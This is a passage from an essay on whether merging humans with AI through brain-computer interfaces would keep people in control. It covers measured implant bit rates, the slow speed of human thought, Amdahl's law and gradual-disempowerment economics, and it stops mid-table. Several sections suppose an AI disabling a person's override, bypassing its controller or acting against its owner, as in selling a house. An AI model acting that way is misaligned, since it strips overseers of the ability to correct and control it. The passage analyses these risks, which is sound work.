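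A shorter delay would let someone step in sooner, but only if they noticed that something was wrong. CryptoSlate reports that Buterin considers AI closely tied to human users less risky than AI that acts independently, though he worries that the changes could be irreversible and give powerful people even more power. He would like a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work instead of closed companies.

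Musk's position is less clear. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that in 2014 he posted that he hoped people were not just "the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. By October 2026 he was suggesting that filling this role could count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026).

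Musk still supports BCIs. Early in 2026 he said he would increase production of Neuralink's implants to help people keep pace with superintelligent AI, Mint's *Would you get a brain chip implant?* reports. But in July he told The Economist that people might lose control of AI entirely within ten years, and that it was an illusion to think anyone could control a far more intelligent system, according to Ekonomist's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı*. These statements are compatible if he now expects better communication with AI to make it treat people well, but not to keep them in charge. He had already told Urban in 2017 that ending up like a house cat would be "a good outcome", which may be a reasonable hope but would not leave people in control.

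### The missing account of control

Anyone who wants a merger to keep people in control has to explain how it would do so. In 2021 niplav could find no published explanation of what merging with AI would mean, and found it worrying that someone had founded a company on the idea. Musk's 2017 interviews don't provide one. When Urban objected that computers would still think vastly faster than people after a merger, Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". Altman wrote that people had yet to "figure out what a successful merge looks like", and Ball's essay doesn't describe one.

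niplav tries to fill the gap with some possible designs. In one, the AI presents a person with possible outcomes, she signals through a BCI how much she likes each, and the AI pursues the ones she rates highest. This gives her real influence, but only over the outcomes the AI chooses to show her, and only if she can tell what they would be like to live with. In another design, people with BCIs do all the long-term planning and the AI handles only short-term tasks, since long-term plans are where an AI with the wrong goals could do the most harm. The person keeps control of the direction, but the AI has to wait for her, and a rival without a human planner might not wait.

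A design could also let the person override the AI's actions. Suppose a merged man's AI layer decides to sell his house, and he wants to keep it. The override protects him only if he learns of the sale before it goes through, the AI can't disable the override, and his wish to keep the house is still his own when he decides whether to intervene. A faster connection might help him learn of the sale in time, but it wouldn't secure the other two conditions. If the connection can write to his brain, it could make the last one harder to meet.

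## How much faster could a brain and a computer exchange information?

Musk thinks people have far more in their heads than they can get out, because fingers and voices are slow. An implant that read the brain directly would remove that limit. In 2024 he predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years, "faster than any human could possibly communicate by typing, or speaking", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports a vaguer promise from 30 October 2026, that within a few years the output of Neuralink's implant will vastly exceed the fastest speech or typing. Tesla Mag points out that Neuralink itself has published no date or figure for this.

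For Musk to be right, implants have to become faster than typing and speaking, and people have to have enough they want to say to use the extra speed. Implants are improving quickly, but it is much less clear that people have more to send.

### Measuring the speed of a cursor

An information rate is the number of bits per second that a person or device reliably conveys. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Ten bits can single out one item among 1,024, because ten yes-or-no answers can combine in 2¹⁰ ways.

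Neuralink (2024) calls bits per second the standard measure of speed and accuracy for cursor control, and calculates it from a grid task. One square lights up, and the participant moves the cursor there and clicks. The usual formula is:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − I) / t

Here N is the number of squares, C the number of correct selections, I the number of incorrect ones and t the time in seconds. The logarithm gives the number of bits in each selection. The formula subtracts one from N because an on-screen keyboard needs a delete key, and it subtracts I from C because undoing each mistake takes another selection.

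The public version of Neuralink's test, Webgrid, has 30 rows of 30 squares. The fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* says the best score at the company was set on a 35-by-35 grid. With 1,225 squares, each selection on that grid counts for log₂(1,224), or about 10.3 bits. A participant who makes 70 correct selections and 4 mistakes in a minute has a net score of 66, or about 11.3 bits per second, close to Neuralink's claimed record of 11.32. Reports of the record don't give the grid size, but it makes little difference, since the same score on the smaller grid would take about 69 net selections a minute rather than 66.

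So the record amounts to slightly more than one correct click a second on a grid of about a thousand squares. Someone who clicks at the same pace on a phone's home screen with 24 icons conveys only about 5 bits per second, because each choice rules out fewer alternatives.

On the larger grid, Musk's 100 bits per second would take nearly ten correct clicks a second. A megabit per second would take about 97,000, which is more squares than anyone could even look at in that time. Reaching that rate would require messages that each carry far more information than a click, and it is an open question whether people have such messages to send.

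### How fast implants are now

Cursor control has improved a lot in less than ten years. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three participants in a 2017 Stanford study reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, reached 4.6 in his first research session in 2024 and later 8.0. In January 2026, the company said that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and that several of its participants had reached that range.

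A participant known as P15 set the record of 11.32 in October 2026, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). Neuralink's previous best was 10.39. The company had trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings, which helped the software adjust as the signals drifted over time. Some participants now calibrate their decoder for about 10 minutes a week instead of 10 minutes a day, which may matter more to them than the record.

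All these recent figures come from Neuralink, and no independent group has verified them. The company also claims that 11.32 bits per second exceeds the performance of most able-bodied people, but Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, for example, people using an ordinary mouse scored only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second on a different pointing test, while the best score at Neuralink was 17.1. The best implant users now seem to control a cursor about as well as many people control a mouse. That is remarkable for people who can't move their hands, but it gives others little reason to have surgery.

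Implants can also produce text. According to Mass General Brigham, the BrainGate research group assigns each keyboard letter to a finger and a movement (up, down or curled), and a language model corrects the resulting text. Two paralysed participants typed at up to 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink reports up to 40 words a minute with a similar method.

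Decoding attempted speech is faster. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that one participant in Neuralink's speech trial reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8%. The company is aiming for 140, about the pace of conversation. The result is still early, and El Español notes it has no scientific certification.

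Academic groups have recently concentrated on accuracy. They can compare their decoders more easily by testing them on the same recordings, the Brain-to-Text 2025 benchmark. The decoder in Roth's (2026) thesis at the Vienna University of Technology got 10.33% of the words wrong, against 11.06% for the best earlier system of the same type. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* presents a decoder that works on imagined as well as attempted speech. Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't establish that a decoder is reliable outside the laboratory. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, a user called Casey describes nearly two years with a speech and cursor implant at home. The speech decoder delighted him, but he also needed a mouse before he could work independently.

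### How fast people are

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people process only about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they searched about a century of earlier research and converted the results into bits, rather than running new experiments.

Their method is to work out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second if a word has five characters. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so a character carries only about one bit on average, instead of the five or six it would carry if each of the dozens of keys were equally likely. The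 typist therefore conveys about 10 bits per second.

Most people are slower than that. The New York Times (2024) gives an average typing speed of 51 words a minute. The same conversion, at five characters a word and one bit a character, puts typists, speakers and implants on one scale:

| | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, typing by attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
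| Neuralink, typing by imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Speech implant in a 2023 study | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink, one participant in the speech trial | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Comfortable pace for a spoken presentation | 160 | 13.3 |

The figures are rough and ignore errors. Still, Neuralink's speech result is already faster than the average typist, and even the company's target speed is slower than someone giving a talk.

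Fingers and tongues might be keeping these numbers low, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A recent record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in roughly 12 bits per second, then needed slightly longer to solve it. If his hands were limiting his speed, the inspection should have taken a small fraction of the total time. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

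Zheng and Meister also list faster activities: 39 bits per second for speech (from a study of 17 languages), 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The speech figure may be higher because the method behind it discounts less of the predictability of language. So 10 bits per second is only a rough estimate, and the true limit could be several times higher, though matching a megabit per second would take a 100,000-fold increase.

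The senses transmit information very quickly. Each eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour, and Zheng and Meister estimate that the cones in one eye can together transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain reduces sensory information by a factor of about 100 million to the few bits that guide what a person does, and nobody has explained why the ratio is so large. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as the whole person.

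That is why adding electrodes may not make anyone communicate much faster. If each of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's implant picked up a single neuron, the recording could contain about 10,000 bits per second, but P15 conveyed only 11, because most brain activity isn't an attempt to say something. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that richer recordings are still worth having because they make it easier to recover the person's slow stream of intended messages with fewer mistakes. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, since they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second.

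### Could people think faster than they act?

Paradromics, a company that makes a rival implant and so has an interest in the answer, objects that simple decision tasks miss most of what the brain does. A player who sees a cat and shoots left has conveyed one bit, but her brain has also processed the animal's colour and surroundings. Moving a body is richer still. Paradromics considers 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, and updates them ten times a second:

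14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025), neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei makes a similar point about walking, though he calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight".

People don't choose most of the extra information. In Jiang's example, a person turning one face of a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn, while practised movements, reflexes and the sense of touch control her grip. All that detail would help an implant move a paralysed arm naturally, but it wouldn't help an implant tell an AI what its user wants. Paradromics itself concludes that the mind seems to be more limited than the body, which counts against the idea that the body is holding the mind back.

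Paradromics has reported more than 200 bits per second for its own device. This figure measures how much information the device can recover about the state of a brain, which can be far more than the person is trying to communicate. The company accepts that the benchmark doesn't apply directly to other uses.

A fast stream of thought that behaviour never reveals is harder to rule out. Every measurement in Zheng and Meister's survey depends on something a person did, even if it was only recalling a pack of cards, so a thought that never affected behaviour would not be counted. Jiang accepts that plans or meanings might run faster inside the head and says that the size of any such stream "remains an empirical question". Anyone who has had a whole argument in mind and then needed ten minutes to explain it will find the idea plausible.

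Zheng and Meister call this feeling "the Musk illusion". A person could think any of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though all those thoughts are already there, but they come one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider one line of play after another, though following a hundred at once would give them a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't have many thoughts in parallel. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the study, told the magazine that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get round the limit.

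Jiang also argues from evolution. Mammals' brains differ in size by a factor of several thousand, yet many of their rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because the brain has to keep time with muscles that work at similar speeds. If so, it would be surprising if intentions ran thousands of times faster than the body. This argument is suggestive at best, because a brain could keep time with the muscles while some of its other processes ran faster.

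The person with the ten-minute argument may have had only a strong sense of where it was going, and worked out the steps while talking. In that case there would be no finished argument for an implant to send. The evidence favours this view, at least over one that allows gains as large as Musk predicts, but it doesn't rule out a severalfold gain.

A faster stream would also need filtering, because someone writing a polite email to his landlord may think of several words he doesn't want to send. As decoders pick up more imagined speech, he needs a way to choose which words are sent, and choosing takes time. Software can save some of that time by guessing his choices, but that makes it harder to say how much of the email is his.

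### Getting information into the brain

People already take in text faster than they produce it. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book that argues against building superintelligence. Its page *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* points out that most people already own a screen, which is an excellent device for getting information from the internet into their brains, and that the visual cortex is good at absorbing words. For output, it describes keyboards, mice and steering wheels as hard, though not impossible, to beat.

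To improve on reading, an implant would have to connect the facts it delivers with what the person already believes and knows how to do. It would have to do this in what the site calls the brain's own "data format". Researchers are a long way from decoding that format, and nobody can write in it.

The quantity of information is a much smaller obstacle. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could carry that in about five minutes. But a medical student who looks at every page of a textbook in an afternoon still can't treat a patient. Even after the words have reached her brain, she needs years to make sense of them and learn to use them.

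Physical skills also depend on the body that performs them. Jiang points out that if an implant copied a concert pianist's brain activity into a beginner, the pattern would have to fit the beginner's hands, muscles and sense of touch, which differ from the pianist's. Stimulation might help the beginner learn faster by giving better feedback, but that is far from waking up able to play. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly, so his argument doesn't rule out uploading a chemistry course.

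Musk recognises part of the problem. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that very fast communication between two people would work only if both had implants, because a listener without one couldn't absorb it. An AI could absorb a person's thoughts at almost any speed, but the person would still have to understand its reply.

### What a faster channel would change

The gain is largest for people who can't speak or move. Going from a few words a minute to 75 can let someone hold a conversation again, and better accuracy means fewer mistakes to correct. Healthy people would gain much less. Neuralink's goal of 140 words a minute is nearly three times the average typing speed, but anyone who can speak can already reach it by dictating. An implant would let them do this silently and with their hands free, and might cut the delay before a command takes effect.

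A slow channel can also have large effects. El Español reports that in October 2026 Neuralink's engineers showed a prototype that lets a participant give a task to an AI agent by attempting to speak. "Sell the house" has 14 characters, so it carries about 14 bits. A fast typist can enter it in under two seconds, and the agent could then spend a week finding a buyer.

The instruction to stop the sale is just as short, so the hard part for the owner would be noticing in time that she needed to send it. Getting information into her brain faster might help, but only if it helped her understand the contract as well as see it. Even a tenfold improvement would be a fixed gain, while AI would keep getting faster.

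## Would the human part of a merged system still contribute anything?

Even a merger that worked perfectly might leave people with nothing useful to do. Since at least the early 1990s, critics have argued that as the machine part of a joined mind improves, the human part will matter less and less, until leaving it out would give better results. Some reason that the brain would do almost none of the computing, others that the machine would spend nearly all its time waiting for the brain. Writers often treat these arguments as one, but they have different weaknesses, and neither shows by itself that people would lose control.

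### Moravec's diver

*Pigs in Cyberspace*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992), gives an early version. It imagines a distant future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network. Human minds that have moved from their brains into software live there alongside programs at least as clever as people. They all trade to pay for the memory and computing time they need to survive. Any that earn too little shrink and eventually disappear, or merge with another venture.

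Moravec expects human minds to do badly in this market. A human mind needs a simulated body to stay sane, and it can deal with the network only by turning everything into something it can picture. Another program might appear as an animal or a demon, a piece of data as a book, and an accounting entry as a gold coin. This translation uses computing time, which costs money. Moravec compares the human to someone in a deep-diving suit, plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

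A few people might survive by making "human-flavored art". The rest would have a strong reason to cut their costs. They could start by dropping the simulated body and keeping only the details they notice. They would still be at a disadvantage, so they might buy programs from the AIs to replace some of their innermost mental processes. Each purchase would make sense on its own, but Moravec thinks a mind that made enough of them would no longer be human in any sense.

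Implant users could become irrelevant in the same way. Suppose a translator has an AI module that can render a contract in a second, and she takes an hour to read the result. To keep her prices down, she stops reading the routine contracts. Later she lets the module decide which ones are routine, and then which clauses to raise with the client. After ten years the business is doing well and she plays no part in it. She handed over each task herself, because her rivals were doing the same.

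Moravec put the point more bluntly in another article, in a line the economist Robin Hanson (2000) quoted on a mailing list: "in the long run, survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing". That is true in a market where every mind has to earn a living, but less clearly true of people who have savings, a pension or government support. Whether they could rely on those is a separate question.

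### The brain's share of the computing

In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended connecting brains directly to computers, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, agreed and suggested using nanobots, microscopic robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons. But he thought this would keep people level with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. He estimated that electronic circuits were already 100 million times as fast as the connections between neurons, and he expected computers to keep improving while the brain stayed much the same. He credited Moravec with concluding that a hybrid brain would end up 99.999…% nonbiological, which would make the biological part "pretty trivial".

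This didn't trouble Kurzweil, who sees machine intelligence as a product of human intelligence, and so as the next step for a civilisation of people and their technology.

Hugo de Garis (2001) draws a much darker conclusion from the same kind of arithmetic in *The Artilect War*, published as a book in 2005. De Garis, who built artificial brains professionally, claims that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain. He imagines a mother who adds such a grain to her newborn baby's brain. The child would then use only about a trillionth of its mental capacity for human thoughts. De Garis concludes that the mother has in effect killed her baby and is left with an "artilect in human disguise". He uses "artilect" to mean a machine of godlike intelligence.

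In a later paper with the same title, de Garis shows how he gets such numbers. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10⁴ connections each, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. A hand-held object that stored one bit on every atom, and could switch each atom in a quadrillionth of a second, would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second, a trillion trillion times as many. He expected computer memory to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, and it is still nowhere near that. But even if he overestimated the machine by a factor of a trillion, the brain would do only a trillionth of the merged system's computing.

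The brain's share of the total capacity could well become tiny, but it is much less clear why that should matter. If the grain of sugar has about a trillion times the capacity of a brain, then a trillionth of the total is still one whole brain, and the baby in the story can think as many human thoughts as any other child. De Garis also concedes that capacity isn't intelligence, noting that the best supercomputers of the time came close to his figure for the brain's capacity but were still far from intelligent by human standards.

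Counting bits gives odd results even for people without implants. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second, a woman's deliberate choices make up about a thousandth of a trillionth of the processing that de Garis attributes to her brain, yet they determine whom she marries and where she lives. The two figures measure different things, but the bit-counting argument fails for that reason, because the amount of processing around a decision is a poor guide to how much depends on it.

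A person could direct a much larger system by supplying a few bits of information at the right moment, much as a thermostat controls a furnace. A household thermostat can run for a year or more on two small batteries, while the furnace burns enough gas to heat the house, yet the temperature of the house depends on the thermostat's setting.

A thermostat can control a furnace because the furnace stays off until it gets a signal and can't rewire itself. An AI that makes plans is less like a furnace, because it might have its own reasons to bypass the person controlling it. So people who do only a small share of a merged system's computing could still control it, but only if the connection between the human and AI parts gives them that control.

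In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI, Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reply to de Garis and Kurzweil that the outcome depends on how engineers extend the brain. If an extension shares the brain's basic architecture and grows into it gradually, the person might remain roughly human and keep her original values. But attaching programs quite unlike a brain might substantially change how the original part works. Kurzweil's percentage doesn't distinguish between these cases because it measures only living tissue, and a woman who is 99.999% electronic might still think in an entirely human way.

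She might have trouble making a living, though, because a brain-like extension would probably share some of the inefficiencies of Moravec's diver, and she would be competing with people who had attached something faster. Sotala and Yampolskiy still listed merging with machines among the most promising responses for the medium term.

### Waiting for the human

By 2024 Roman Yampolskiy was stressing a different problem. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Neuralink 'Incredible Technology' Can Make Humans 'Superhuman,' Says AI Expert* reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Neuralink's technology had great potential for some uses, but warned of a future "biological bottleneck". A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process, which limits the speed of the whole. This objection is more serious than the one about shares, because a slow part can hold up a fast one even if it does very little.

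Suppose an engineer needs 1,000 hours to design a bridge. She teams up with an AI that works 1,000 times as fast, but 5% of the work has to go through her because she chooses between the options and approves the plans. Her part still takes 50 hours. The AI does the other 950 hours of work in 57 minutes, so together they need about 51 hours.

If people must do a share h of the work, and an AI does the rest s times as fast as they would, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

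1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when only part of it can be sped up. For the bridge, h is 0.05 and s is 1,000.

| Who designs the bridge | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 1,000 | 1 |
| Engineer with the AI | 51 | 20 |
| Engineer with an AI 100 million times as fast as she is | 50 | 20 |
| Engineer working at double speed, with the original AI | 26 | 39 |
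| The original AI alone | 1 | 1,000 |

The engineer does 5% of the work and takes up 98% of the time. A faster AI would hardly help, even at Kurzweil's ratio for electronic circuits, because her part would still take 50 hours. Doubling her own speed would nearly halve the total. A firm that insists on keeping someone in the process therefore gains more by speeding her up than by buying a faster machine, which is probably the best economic argument for enhancing people. But an AI working alone, which a customer can also consider, is still about 26 times as fast as the enhanced engineer and her AI.

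For the pair to finish in two hours, twice what the AI needs alone, she would have to do her part about 48 times as fast. Nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person think even twice as fast. If one did make her 48 times as fast, and AI then became ten times faster, an AI working alone would finish the bridge in six minutes, while the pair would still take more than an hour. niplav pointed out this problem with a fixed gain.

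The website If Anyone Builds It compares merging with AI to building a cyborg horse that can keep up with a racing car. Someone could in principle build one, but nobody could have done it before the first cars or at about the same time, even with a twenty-year head start. Horses enhanced with the technology of 1908 would have been no match for Ford's Model T, launched that year. Similarly, an implant that let someone run ten computers at once wouldn't help much when an AI could run a million of them and work ten thousand times as fast.

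The comparison assumes that rebuilding an animal is harder than starting afresh. That seems right for brains, since an AI developer doesn't have to fit anything into a skull or keep a patient alive. The site also raises the possibility that research on interfaces would speed up AI development, because half-understood findings about how the brain stores beliefs could inspire AI researchers before anyone had finished the implant. It still supports making people smarter in the hope that they would find a way out of the danger, but not as a means of keeping up with AI.

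Competition could remove people from such systems without anyone deciding that they should go. Suppose two firms bid to design the bridge. One employs an engineer and offers the plans next week, while the other offers them this afternoon and has no engineer's salary to pay. The first firm may believe that its engineer makes its bridges better, but if clients can't see the difference, it will lose contracts until it lets her go or closes.

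The faster system doesn't always win, however. If the site also needs 500 hours of soil tests that can't be sped up and must come before the design work, the engineer and her AI take 551 hours and the AI alone takes 501. She makes the project only 10% slower, and a client might gladly accept that to have someone who is accountable for the result. A person's slowness is the biggest disadvantage in work that consists entirely of thinking, and in contests where the other side reacts at once. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that automated systems sometimes do harm before a human supervisor can respond, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which rapid automated trading contributed.

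### How long does it take to say what you want?

The calculation for the bridge assumes that 5% of the work has to go through a person, however large the job is. That may be wrong, because the time people need to decide what they want doesn't have to grow with the amount of work. It takes a minute to tell a builder that you want a bedroom on the ground floor, whether he will lay 1,000 bricks or 100,000.

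If the engineer decided only where the bridge should go and what it should carry, she might need six minutes. Her share of the work would fall to 0.01% and the speed-up would rise to about 909, close to the 1,000 the AI reaches alone. On a project ten times the size, the same six minutes would allow a speed-up of 990. So people could set the goals of a very fast system without slowing it much, at least until AI became so fast that six minutes was a long wait.

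Checking whether the plans match what the person asked for takes more work, because someone has to read them, and longer plans take longer to read. She could read a sample. She could also ask another AI to check all of them, but then she has to trust that AI. People also discover some of what they want only after the work has started. A couple who ask for a large kitchen may realise, when they see the drawings, that they would rather keep the garden. If the AI finishes the drawings and orders the concrete within the same minute, they will realise this too late.

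How much work people have to do themselves therefore depends on how far they can trust the AI. Six minutes might be enough if it reliably does what they would want, but otherwise even 5% might be too little to catch its mistakes. This is awkward for supporters of a merger, because an engineer who can safely leave everything else to the AI could use a keyboard for those six minutes instead of an implant. An implant would be most valuable where she has to follow the AI's work closely, but that is also where waiting for her would slow the work most.

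### Comparative advantage and the price of feed

A person who is worse than an AI at everything might still have a job. Economists explain this by comparative advantage: each side in a trade gains by doing the work for which it gives up the least other work, even if one side is better at every task.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can draft 1,000 contracts or design 100 gardens, while a woman can draft one contract or design half a garden. The AI's owner gives up ten contracts for every garden it designs, while the woman gives up only two for every garden she designs. If she designs gardens and the owner gives her five contracts for each, they both do better than they would alone. This works as long as computing time is scarce. If the owner had idle machines, he could use them to design gardens without giving up any contracts.

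She may not be able to live on what she earns, though. If an hour of the AI's time costs a dollar, a contract is worth a tenth of a cent. She does half a garden an hour, which earns her the equivalent of two and a half contracts, or a quarter of a cent.

Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate the danger with an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. The number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. By 1924 the internal combustion engine had reduced it to fewer than two million. Clark observes that all of the horses could have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. A horse with mechanical implants would also have had to earn its upkeep, which would have included the cost of the implants.

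Unlike horses, people own things. Hanson argues that if AIs respect property rights, people need to worry less about what else the AIs want. The survey compares this to retirement. Old people keep their savings after they stop working, even though younger people could band together and take the money, and humanity might retire on its wealth in the same way. Moravec expected more efficient robots to squeeze people out of existence without government help, but he thought taxes could support a human population for a long time.

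Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that trade or property would be enough. People who want to build on a forest clear it rather than trade with the animals there, and an AI that could replace people with better trading partners might treat them the same way. Even an AI that respected people's property could ruin them by selling them addictive products or talking them into one bad deal after another. The comparison with retirement is also weak because young workers respect the savings of the old partly out of self-interest, since they expect to grow old, and an AI would not share that motive.

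### Does control depend on being needed?

Even if people could retire comfortably, the question of who runs the world would remain. People might keep control without contributing anything, as a taxi passenger chooses the destination without driving. But the driver follows her directions because she is paying him, and most people can pay for taxis because somebody needs their work. If nobody needed their work, people might lose that control.

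In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues use this connection to explain how humanity could lose control. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't function without human work and thought, so a society that fails to meet people's basic needs eventually collapses. They think most people underestimate how much this dependence on human work keeps the systems serving people, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

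In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product, and pay for work has stayed near 60% for over a century. The economy therefore mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work instead, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers. They would lose much of their power as customers, and also the power to strike, because employers could do without them.

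The process could begin with ordinary business decisions, even if no AI disobeys anyone or seeks power. A company that keeps close human oversight of its AI would be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. This is the problem of the engineer and her bridge on the scale of a whole economy. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Expectations can add to the pressure. If students think AI will soon do the accounts, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will then need AI for that work.

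People also could not easily use one kind of power to protect another. Voters might ask the state to preserve their jobs, but the companies that profit from AI would have more and more money to spend on influencing the state. A government funded by taxes from AI companies, instead of taxes on wages, would also have less reason to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it would not be enough to make each AI do what its designers intend, since an AI could do that while helping a company lobby against its former employees.

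They describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people live well, perhaps better than now, on shares, welfare payments or a basic income. They have still lost control, because most economic activity has nothing to do with what they want and they cannot redirect it. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities in a world that looks rich.

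No economy has ever run without people, so nobody knows how much being needed protects them. Oil states allow a partial comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway, which earns a great deal from oil, was a democracy before it found the oil and is still a secure one. Institutions can apparently survive when a government needs its taxpayers less, at least for some decades and in a country where most adults still have jobs.

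*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, points out that both assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. These two trends may not be able to continue together. Chip factories need reliable electricity, skilled staff, peaceful borders and customers, so a society in which millions of people had lost their livelihoods might become too unstable to keep producing better AI. That instability could halt the process before it was complete. The objection is weaker against the milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable and the economy thrives throughout.

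People could also use the power they still have to secure an income before they lose their jobs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from the spread of AI through the loss of paid work to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the effort to reduce this risk would have to come late in that sequence, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. A guaranteed income would prevent hunger, but it wouldn't restore the power to strike, and a government that pays everyone's income can attach conditions to it. Voting shares in the AI companies would give people more of a say, if the companies and the courts kept honouring them.

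People can be irrelevant and still have some control. Pensioners vote, and shareholders appoint the directors of firms where they have never worked. But votes and shares count only as long as somebody enforces the rules. A worker who is hard to replace has power that needs no enforcement, because it is in her employer's interest to listen to her. If AI takes that power away, people will have to rely entirely on the rules, at a time when others have more to gain by changing them.

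A merger would help with this only if it kept people hard to replace, and the bridge example suggests it would not do so for long. Lawmakers could keep the engineer in her job by requiring a person to approve every design, but a country without such a law might build its bridges sooner. Her control would depend on whether she could refuse to sign. With an implant, she might review more of the plans before deciding. But her refusal would stop the bridge only because the law required her approval, and the same law would protect an engineer without an implant.

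## What do people add when they work with AI today?

No merged mind exists, so nobody can measure what a person contributes to one. The closest available test is a person working with an AI through a screen. If people stop being useful as machines improve, that should already be visible in tasks where the AI is stronger than the person.

Ordinary hybrids differ from a merger in ways that could affect the result. In a hybrid, the person has to read the AI's output, and she can ignore it. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) also distinguishes a tool from a true enhancement, which changes how someone's own mind or body works. A calculator multiplies for its owner without making her better at arithmetic, whereas a merger is supposed to improve her own abilities. A hybrid might therefore fail for a reason that a merger would remove, such as the person misreading the AI's advice. Hybrids are a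 fairer test of whether someone who is worse at a task than the AI can still improve on the AI's work.

### Better than people, worse than the best of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well the AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. The researchers could then test whether the combination beat the person alone, and whether it beat the better of the two alone. The second, stricter comparison is the one that matters for whether people remain relevant. A beginner at chess who copies a program's moves plays far better than before, but no better than the program does without her.

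The experiments used different scoring systems, so the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary:

g = (average score of the hybrid − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two.

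The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the hybrid beat both of them, by 0.46 on average. Where the AI was better, the hybrid did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One study in the collection used the same screen layout and an AI of the same accuracy for three tasks, and two of them came out in opposite ways:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
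|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
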